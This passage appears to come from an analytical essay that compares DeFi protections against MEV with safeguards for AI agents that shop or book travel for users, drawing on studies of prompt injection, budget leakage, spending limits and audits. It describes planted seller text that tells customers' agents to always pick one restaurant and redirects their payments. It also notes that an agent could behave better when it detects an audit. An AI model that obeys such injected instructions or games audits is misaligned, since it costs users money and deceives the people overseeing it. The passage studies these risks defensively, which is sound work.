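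Pouryousef and colleagues provide the best evidence from deployed systems, which suggests that such ads are still rare. But they couldn't check servers that require a login, and they measured only what the tools returned. They didn't measure whether any AI agent passed the ads on to a user or bought anything because of them.

### How outsiders exploit AI agents

An outsider may be able to deceive an AI agent that is acting in the user's interest. In the Microsoft simulation, some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. They invented awards and reviews, made alarming claims about competitors, or used prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the AI agent. One example was a claim that customers' AI agents must always choose a particular restaurant.

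Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, although a stronger prompt injection sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were vulnerable, and prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the manipulative business.

The stronger models' encouraging results are weak evidence of safety against a determined attacker, because Bansal and colleagues used a fixed set of attacks. A real attacker can keep trying until something works, or design a trap for one target, as the attacker who drained the jaredfromsubway bot did.

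A seller may not need to deceive the AI agent at all if it can work out how much the user would pay. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had an AI agent shop for headphones by talking to a seller's AI agent. In one version, the buyer's AI agent had only a description of the customer, such as a consultant who travels often. The researchers wrote six descriptions to match budgets from $50 to $500. In the other version, it had the exact budget and an instruction to keep it secret. Another model then read the conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay:

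| What the buyer's AI agent knew | Rise in the estimate per extra $1 of budget | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the customer | $1.00 | $48 |
| A secret budget | $0.21 | $92 |

The description revealed more than the secret number did. An AI agent that shops like a consultant asks the questions a consultant would ask, which reveal roughly what the customer can afford. When the researchers removed every mention of the customer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations, the estimate still rose by $0.93 per dollar.

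This resembles a searcher reading a user's limit price in the mempool, but the estimates are probably much more accurate than a seller could make in practice. The researchers designed each description to suggest a particular budget, and real people's budgets don't match their descriptions as closely. No seller in the experiment used the estimates to raise a price, so the results don't show that the leaked information lost users money.

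AI agents that trade on blockchains could face the same attacks as other users. *When AI Agents Meet MEV* (Ye, Xu and Wu, 2026) argues that these agents are especially exposed because they follow regular rules. An attacker who learns when and on which blockchain an agent trades can buy first without seeing any pending transaction.

The evidence for this is a simulation. A program trades about once every 10 periods, and an attacker uses its last 20 trades to guess when and where the next one will come. If the program never varies, the attacker is right 100% of the time, but that result follows from the set-up. Moderate random changes to timing, size and route cut its success rate to 54%, and larger changes cut it to 16%. An AI agent built on a language model may be less predictable than the unvarying program, since such models often answer the same prompt differently.

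The paper also concludes that moderate randomization cuts exposure to MEV by more than half, but "exposure" here means how often the attacker guesses correctly, not how much money is lost.

Ye and colleagues collected 23,000 real swaps on Ethereum, Arbitrum and Base to measure price differences between the networks. Prices differed by an average of 0.044% between Ethereum and Arbitrum and 0.013% between Arbitrum and Base. The data don't identify which traders were AI agents, and the paper records no attack on an agent.

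The bot on Base that exploited three wallets' regular trades is better evidence that predictability is dangerous. Nobody has shown that an AI agent controlled those wallets, but the attack would have worked just as well if one had.

So far, attackers may have had little to gain from most AI agents. Ye and colleagues report that by early 2026 AI agents had made over 140 million payments on blockchains, worth $43 million. The average payment was about 31 cents, far too little to be worth sandwiching even if it had been a swap.

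## Which protections carry over to AI agents?

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to book a three-day trip to Chicago for at most $1,200. A suitable trip is on sale for $900, but the agent books one for $1,180, close to the user's maximum. It has obeyed the instruction, just as a solver does when it delivers only the user's minimum and keeps the rest.

DeFi has used hard limits, competition, audits, bonds and secrecy against executors who do this. They work as well as they do partly because a token swap is an unusually simple task:

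| | Token swap | Booking a trip |
|---|---|---|
| A good result | More tokens | The right mix of price, times, comfort and location |
| Price to compare with | Pools and exchanges always have one | Varies by website, hour and sometimes customer |
| Record | Public ledger | Private records of several companies |
| Settlement | The whole trade succeeds or fails at once | Separate payments, and the trip itself comes weeks later |
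| What the executor knows about the user | Tokens, amount and limit price | Perhaps the user's emails, calendar and finances |
| Usual reason for a bad result | Somebody profits | Error, training, a sponsor or manipulation by a seller |

Some of these differences help the traveler, who can often cancel a hotel or dispute a card charge. Nobody can reverse a swap, and *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) gives this as a main reason why an AI agent can do more damage on a blockchain than on an ordinary web service. But if a swap can't meet the user's limit, it fails and the user loses only the gas fee. With a trip, the AI agent might pay $500 for a nonrefundable flight before the hotel rises from $600 to $760, and the user then has to exceed the $1,200 limit or waste the flight.

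### Hard limits

A limit price works because a program can check it by comparing two numbers. It can check the $1,200 maximum the same way, but not whether a hotel is "decent."

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, applies such limits to purchases by AI agents. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes what happens when the user isn't there to approve the final purchase:

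1. The AI agent drafts the limits. Ordinary software, with no AI model involved, shows them to the user for approval and creates a signed "open mandate".
2. The AI agent finds a trip, and the seller signs the exact offer.
3. The AI agent signs a "closed mandate" for that offer and presents both mandates.
4. The seller checks that the items fit the limits. Payment companies check the amount and the recipient.
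5. The seller and the payment processor return signed receipts, which the user can later use as evidence in a dispute.

According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the user can limit the price, the total budget for repeated payments, the payment date, the sellers and the items. To limit the items, the user has to approve particular products by their identifiers, which suits buying a pair of shoes better than booking a trip. A single list of items also can't cover two separate checkouts, so a flight from one seller and a hotel from another would need two mandates. Developers can add other kinds of limit, but each needs a rule that a program can evaluate.

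The $1,180 trip passes all these checks. AP2 leaves the choice among permitted purchases to the AI agent. Its designers assume nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and argue that the limits cap the damage even when the AI agent chooses badly.

The cap on damage also has gaps. If a compromised AI agent signs two different $1,200 purchases under the same mandate, the rules rely on the agent's own software to stop the second. Payment companies may reject the second purchase but don't have to. The AI agent also drafts the limits, so if it misreads the request and writes $12,000, the user has to notice before approving. The $50 million swap on Aave showed that a ticked box is weak evidence that the user understood what they approved.

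Blockchain wallets can enforce limits too. Algithami describes programmable wallets with their own spending policies, and proposes a standard record of why software allowed or refused each transaction. Borjigin, Stadnyk and colleagues (2026), in *Execution Is the New Attack Surface*, tested hard limits on a simulated trading bot, using Binance prices from September to December 2025. Limits on position size, order rate and slippage, among others, cut the largest fall in the account's value from 46% to 3%. They blocked only 27% of the attacks the researchers injected, so much of the benefit probably came from making each bad trade smaller. (Three of the five authors work for a trading company.)

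Borjigin and colleagues also propose a measure called the delegation gap:

delegation gap = average of (loss × 1 if the action broke the limits, or × 0 if it didn't)

The $1,180 trip adds nothing to this measure, although the user paid $280 more than necessary. A company could therefore report a gap of zero even if its AI agent spent every customer's full budget.

Other standards cover payment and identity. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) discusses x402, which lets an AI agent pay for web services in dollar-pegged tokens, and ERC-8004, a standard for registries of AI agents. Gong also points out that an agent may pass parts of a task to a data provider, a wallet operator, a solver or another agent. Registries and payment records can help show who acted and who was paid, but they don't show whether someone else would have found a better trip.

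### Should the user state the real maximum?

If an AI agent tends to spend whatever it can, the user could name a lower figure. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, works out how much this can gain. Suppose the AI agent responds to different stated maximums like this:

| Stated maximum | What the AI agent books | Worth to the user | User's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 (the truth) | A trip for $1,180 | $1,400 | $220 |
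| $1,000 | A trip for $980 | $1,350 | $370 |
| $800 | A trip for $790 | $1,100 | $310 |
| $600 | Nothing | $0 | $0 |

The user does best by claiming a maximum of $1,000, which gains $150 over telling the truth. Dube calls this difference the AI agent's within-range regret:

W = max U(π(t)) − U(π(θ))

Here θ is the truth, t is any report the user could make, π(t) is what the AI agent does in response, and U is the user's benefit. The maximum is over all possible reports, so W is 370 − 220 = 150. Honesty is the user's best policy exactly when W is zero, meaning that no other report would get the AI agent to do something better for the user.

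The proof is short because choosing a report amounts to choosing one of the results in the table. The theorem is still useful because it separates the loss a user can recover by changing the report from the loss that only a better AI agent can recover. Suppose the $900 trip is worth $1,340 to the user, a net benefit of $440, but no report gets the AI agent to book it. The AI agent then leaves the user $220 worse off than the best trip on the market would. The user can recover $150 of that by understating the budget, and the other $70 only by finding a better AI agent. A low W doesn't show that an AI agent is good, since one that books the same terrible trip whatever the user says has a W of zero.

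Real users don't have this table, so they have to guess what budget to state. Someone who guesses too low and says $600 gets no trip, much as a swap fails when its slippage tolerance is too tight. Understating also works only if the AI agent relies on the stated figure, and an agent that can read the user's emails may work out the real budget anyway.

Safety rules can give clients a reason to exaggerate the values they report. In Dube's test, an AI agent bids for a client in an auction where the winner pays its own bid. Suppose the client values the item at 200 and a rival is equally likely to bid anything from 0 to 300. The best bid is 100, which wins a third of the time and gains 100 when it wins, for an average gain of 33.3. Now suppose the agent bids half the value the client reports, but a safety rule adjusts that bid. A soft cap keeps only 40% of the amount above 40, so a bid of 100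 becomes 64. A hard cap lowers any bid above 40 to 40.

| Safety rule | Honest client's average gain | Most a client can gain by exaggerating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Soft cap | 29.0 | 33.3 |
| Hard cap | 21.3 | 21.3 |

Under the soft cap, the client can get the best bid back by claiming a value of 380. Under the hard cap, exaggerating doesn't help, but no one can get the best bid. Dube proves that any rule that moves honest users away from their best result must either make that result unavailable to everyone or give users a reason to misstate what they want. Dube sees the same incentive behind attempts to get around a chatbot's safety filter by rephrasing a question.

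Suppose a cautious company limits its AI agent to spending 80% of the user's stated maximum for the trip. A user willing to spend $1,200 then has to state a maximum of $1,500. If the signed mandate also uses $1,500, it no longer protects the $300 above the user's real limit.

In July 2026, Dube ran the soft cap on 25 models from five companies, and exaggerating was beneficial with every one. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Dube imposed the cap, 17 of the models placed the same bids throughout, and exaggerating is automatically beneficial once a model bids sensibly. In a second test, which is more useful to designers, five models chose from a list of allowed bids instead of having their bids changed afterwards, and four picked the best bid for an honest client. The list always included that bid, so the rule didn't make them worse off, but the result suggests that an AI agent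 should know which options are allowed before it chooses. Explaining the cap's formula worked for only two of the five because the others got the arithmetic wrong.

### Competition

A solver auction can rank its bids because every solver is filling the same order. Three AI agents that set out to book the same trip may come back with three different trips:

| Proposal | Price | Worth to this user | Net benefit |
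|---|---|---|---|
| Nonstop flight, central hotel | $1,150 | $1,400 | $250 |
| One stop, central hotel | $1,050 | $1,320 | $270 |
| One stop, distant hotel | $850 | $1,000 | $150 |

An auction on price alone would pick the distant hotel, though this user would gain most from the trip for $1,050. No auctioneer can calculate that gain, because only the user knows what each trip is worth. The user could let another AI model judge the proposals, but that model would be one more executor with its own faults. Bansal and colleagues, for example, found that AI models have a habit of taking the first offer.

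Competition between AI agents protects the user much better once the user has chosen a specific flight and hotel, but by then an agent has already done the part of the job where it had the most freedom. Three competing agents may also all miss a $900 trip if they search the same websites or run on the same model.

AI agents have an advantage here, because running three of them costs far less than hiring three travel agents. AP2's signed offers would also help with a problem CoW had, in which solvers won with quotes they didn't honor. With signed offers, the user can compare prices that sellers have committed to.

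### Audits

CoW can audit a swap because the ledger shows what the user received and what the pools would have paid at that moment. When an AI agent books a trip, the receipt shows that the user paid $1,180, but not whether a $900 trip was on sale or whether the agent saw it. The company that runs the agent could save every search result, but it would then control evidence that could be used against it.

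Auditors can, however, repeat a request to an AI agent with one detail changed. Suppose they request the Chicago trip from two accounts at the same time, one with a maximum of $1,200 and the other with a maximum of $2,000. If the bookings cost $1,180 and $1,960, the higher maximum probably caused the higher price. Priyanshu and colleagues used this method, changing only the user's apparent wealth. A CoW auditor can't easily rerun a past auction to see what a solver would have bid under a different limit price.

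Dube shows how to estimate within-range regret from such tests, since calculating it exactly is impractical for a large system. The error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tests, so halving the error takes about four times as many tests. The estimate applies only to the version the auditors tested. If the company quietly updates the model, the auditors have to establish a limit on how much its behavior could have changed or test it again.

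The auditors also need to know what counts as a good trip. They know this for invented customers, whose preferences they write themselves, but real customers may want different things. An AI agent that recognizes a test could also behave better during it than it does for real customers.

### Bonds

A bond deters cheating when its owner cares about losing the money and can lose it under a clear rule. An AI model owns nothing, so the company behind it would have to put up the money. Writing a clear rule is harder. A version of CoW's EBBO rule could make the company pay the difference if the same flight and hotel were cheaper on one of four listed websites. That would catch an inflated price for the same trip, but not the choice of a worse or more expensive trip.

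The right penalty depends on why the AI agent chose badly. Suppose the company earns a 10% commission, so it makes $28 more on the $1,180 trip than on the $900 one. If 1% of overcharged users find out, the earlier condition *p* × *F* > *g* requires a penalty above $2,800 per discovered case, so refunding the $280 overcharge isn't nearly enough.

If the fault comes from training and earns the company nothing, refunds may be enough. With a million such bookings and the same 1% discovery rate, the company would owe $2.8 million, so it has reason to fix the fault if the fix costs less. Unlike the sandwich bots on Solana, a training fault doesn't adapt to escape an audit, and one update can correct it for every user. But until then it can affect every user of the model at once. It also leaves no profits for investigators to trace, and researchers found many of the attacks on swaps by tracing profits.

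A registered reputation could serve as a kind of bond, but only if starting again under a new name is hard. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) warn in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that fake identities are a bigger problem among AI agents and bots than among people.

### Secrecy

Secrecy protects a swap from strangers but much less from a solver, which has to read the order. An AI agent also has to know what the user wants, so secrecy can at most keep the user's information from sellers. AP2 helps by putting the price limit in the mandate for payment companies and giving the seller a separate mandate about the items. But AP2 lets one company play several roles, so a seller that processes its own payments could see the limit. An AI agent can also reveal the budget in conversation, as one did in Alavi and Nozari's experiment with headphones.

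Hiding information from the AI agent itself is harder. An agent that learns from the user's emails about a 9 a.m. meeting and a bad knee can book a better trip than a stranger would, but the same emails may show that the user got a bonus last month. A solver usually needs to see the limit price to take the whole surplus, whereas an AI agent may be able to estimate what the user would pay without being told.

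The user doesn't have to tell the AI agent the budget. The agent could propose trips at several prices, and an ordinary program could then remove those above $1,200. Withholding financial information seems worth the trouble, since it worked well in Priyanshu and colleagues' tests.

### Can cryptography make promises reliable?

Sun and colleagues made an early attempt to draw lessons for AI from MEV. AI agents that work together have to rely on one another's promises, and much research on cooperation assumes a trusted mediator who enforces those promises or truthfully reports how each agent works. Block producers play a similar role on blockchains and profit by reading other people's trades and inserting their own. Sun and colleagues expect mediators between AI agents to profit from their position in a similar way.

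Suppose two AI agents bid $300 and $200 for the last hotel room in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. The winner should pay $200. An operator who sees both bids can add a fake one at $299 and collect $99 more, and the winner can't tell that it was fake. A mediator could also take bribes to misreport how an AI agent works, and no single participant would have the evidence to prove it.

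Cryptography can remove much of the need for this trust. Under commit-reveal, the operator has to choose its fake bid without seeing the other bids. A company can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model. A smart contract can carry out an agreement that neither side can change. Sun and colleagues add that these tools have faced real attackers with millions or billions of dollars at stake, which is a much harder test than a laboratory game.

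This is a strong argument against relying on a mediator's reputation, but it is much weaker as a solution for someone booking a trip. A proof can show that the approved model made the choice, but not that the choice was good or that the hotel's description was true. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that false inputs can defeat even a fully credible commitment. Commit-reveal still lets the operator in the hotel auction prepare several fake bids and open only the most profitable one, unless it loses a deposit for each bid it leaves unopened.

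A binding promise can make an unfair deal easier to impose. Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which an AI agent learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the benefit of cooperating. If the other side can only accept or refuse, it may accept a tiny gain rather than get nothing. In decentralized finance, a user's limit price, the worst price they will accept, is a commitment that a smart contract enforces perfectly, and attackers profit by pushing users to exactly that price.

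Another obstacle is the computation needed to prove that a model ran correctly. In 2023, the proof took 10 to 20 times as long as running the model, and the method worked for models about the size of GPT-2. Proofs have probably become faster since, but models have also grown enormously. The alternative is to monitor behavior and punish violations afterwards. Sun and colleagues note that this fails when one violation can earn far more than the penalty, and mention a loss of $20 million from such a mismatch. CoW's bond has the same problem with very large orders.

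The paper is a call for research and tests no AI agents. Its authors worked for Flashbots, the Ethereum Foundation and Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, all of which would benefit if AI agents adopted blockchains. But the failures it describes are well documented, whether or not blockchains are the best remedy.

### When is a flawed AI agent still worth using?

People hire financial advisers despite the fees because the advisers know more than they do. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI by comparing an agent's values, the accuracy of its beliefs, and its reach (the options available to it but not to the user).

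In one example, Alice and Bob each get a random box and decide whether to open it. They have the same values and beliefs, but Bob can get boxes that Alice can't. Alice gets one of three kinds of box, worth an average of 2, 0 or −1.67. She leaves the last kind shut, so she gains 0.67 per box on average. Bob can also get boxes worth 2.5 or 5, so he averages 1.9. Alice does better by letting Bob act for her as long as he charges less than the difference, 1.23 per box.

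In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, a fee outweighs the benefit of hiring help. A box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal probability. On her own, Alice never opens it, so she makes nothing. Bob charges $50 and learns one amount that isn't in the box before he decides whether to open it. Herrmann and colleagues recommend hiring him, based on a score that counts missed gains as well as money lost. But his choices earn Alice at most $23 on average before the fee, so she loses about $27 each time.

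Trusting an AI agent with every kind of decision is much more demanding. Herrmann and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that such trust makes sense only if a user who learned everything the agent believes and wants would agree with its preferences between any two options. Almost no AI agent could meet this standard, but one that books a single trip doesn't need to. The proof assumes that the user and the agent are perfectly consistent decision-makers, which neither people nor AI models are.

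The user in the trip example might find a trip with a net benefit of $150 after an evening of searching. The AI agent's $1,180 trip has a net benefit of $220. Using the agent is worthwhile unless a better one is available for the same price, even though its trip falls well short of the best on the market.

Hard limits matter a great deal to this decision. Suppose the AI agent usually earns the user that extra $70, but sometimes loses all the money it can reach, with probability *q*. With a firm $1,200 limit, using it pays on average if

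220 × (1 − *q*) − 1,200 × *q* > 150

which holds when *q* is below about 4.9%. If the AI agent can instead reach $50,000 in savings, *q* has to be below about 0.14%. The user can therefore accept a risk of disaster about 35 times as high when the limit is in place, although the limit does nothing to get them a cheaper trip.
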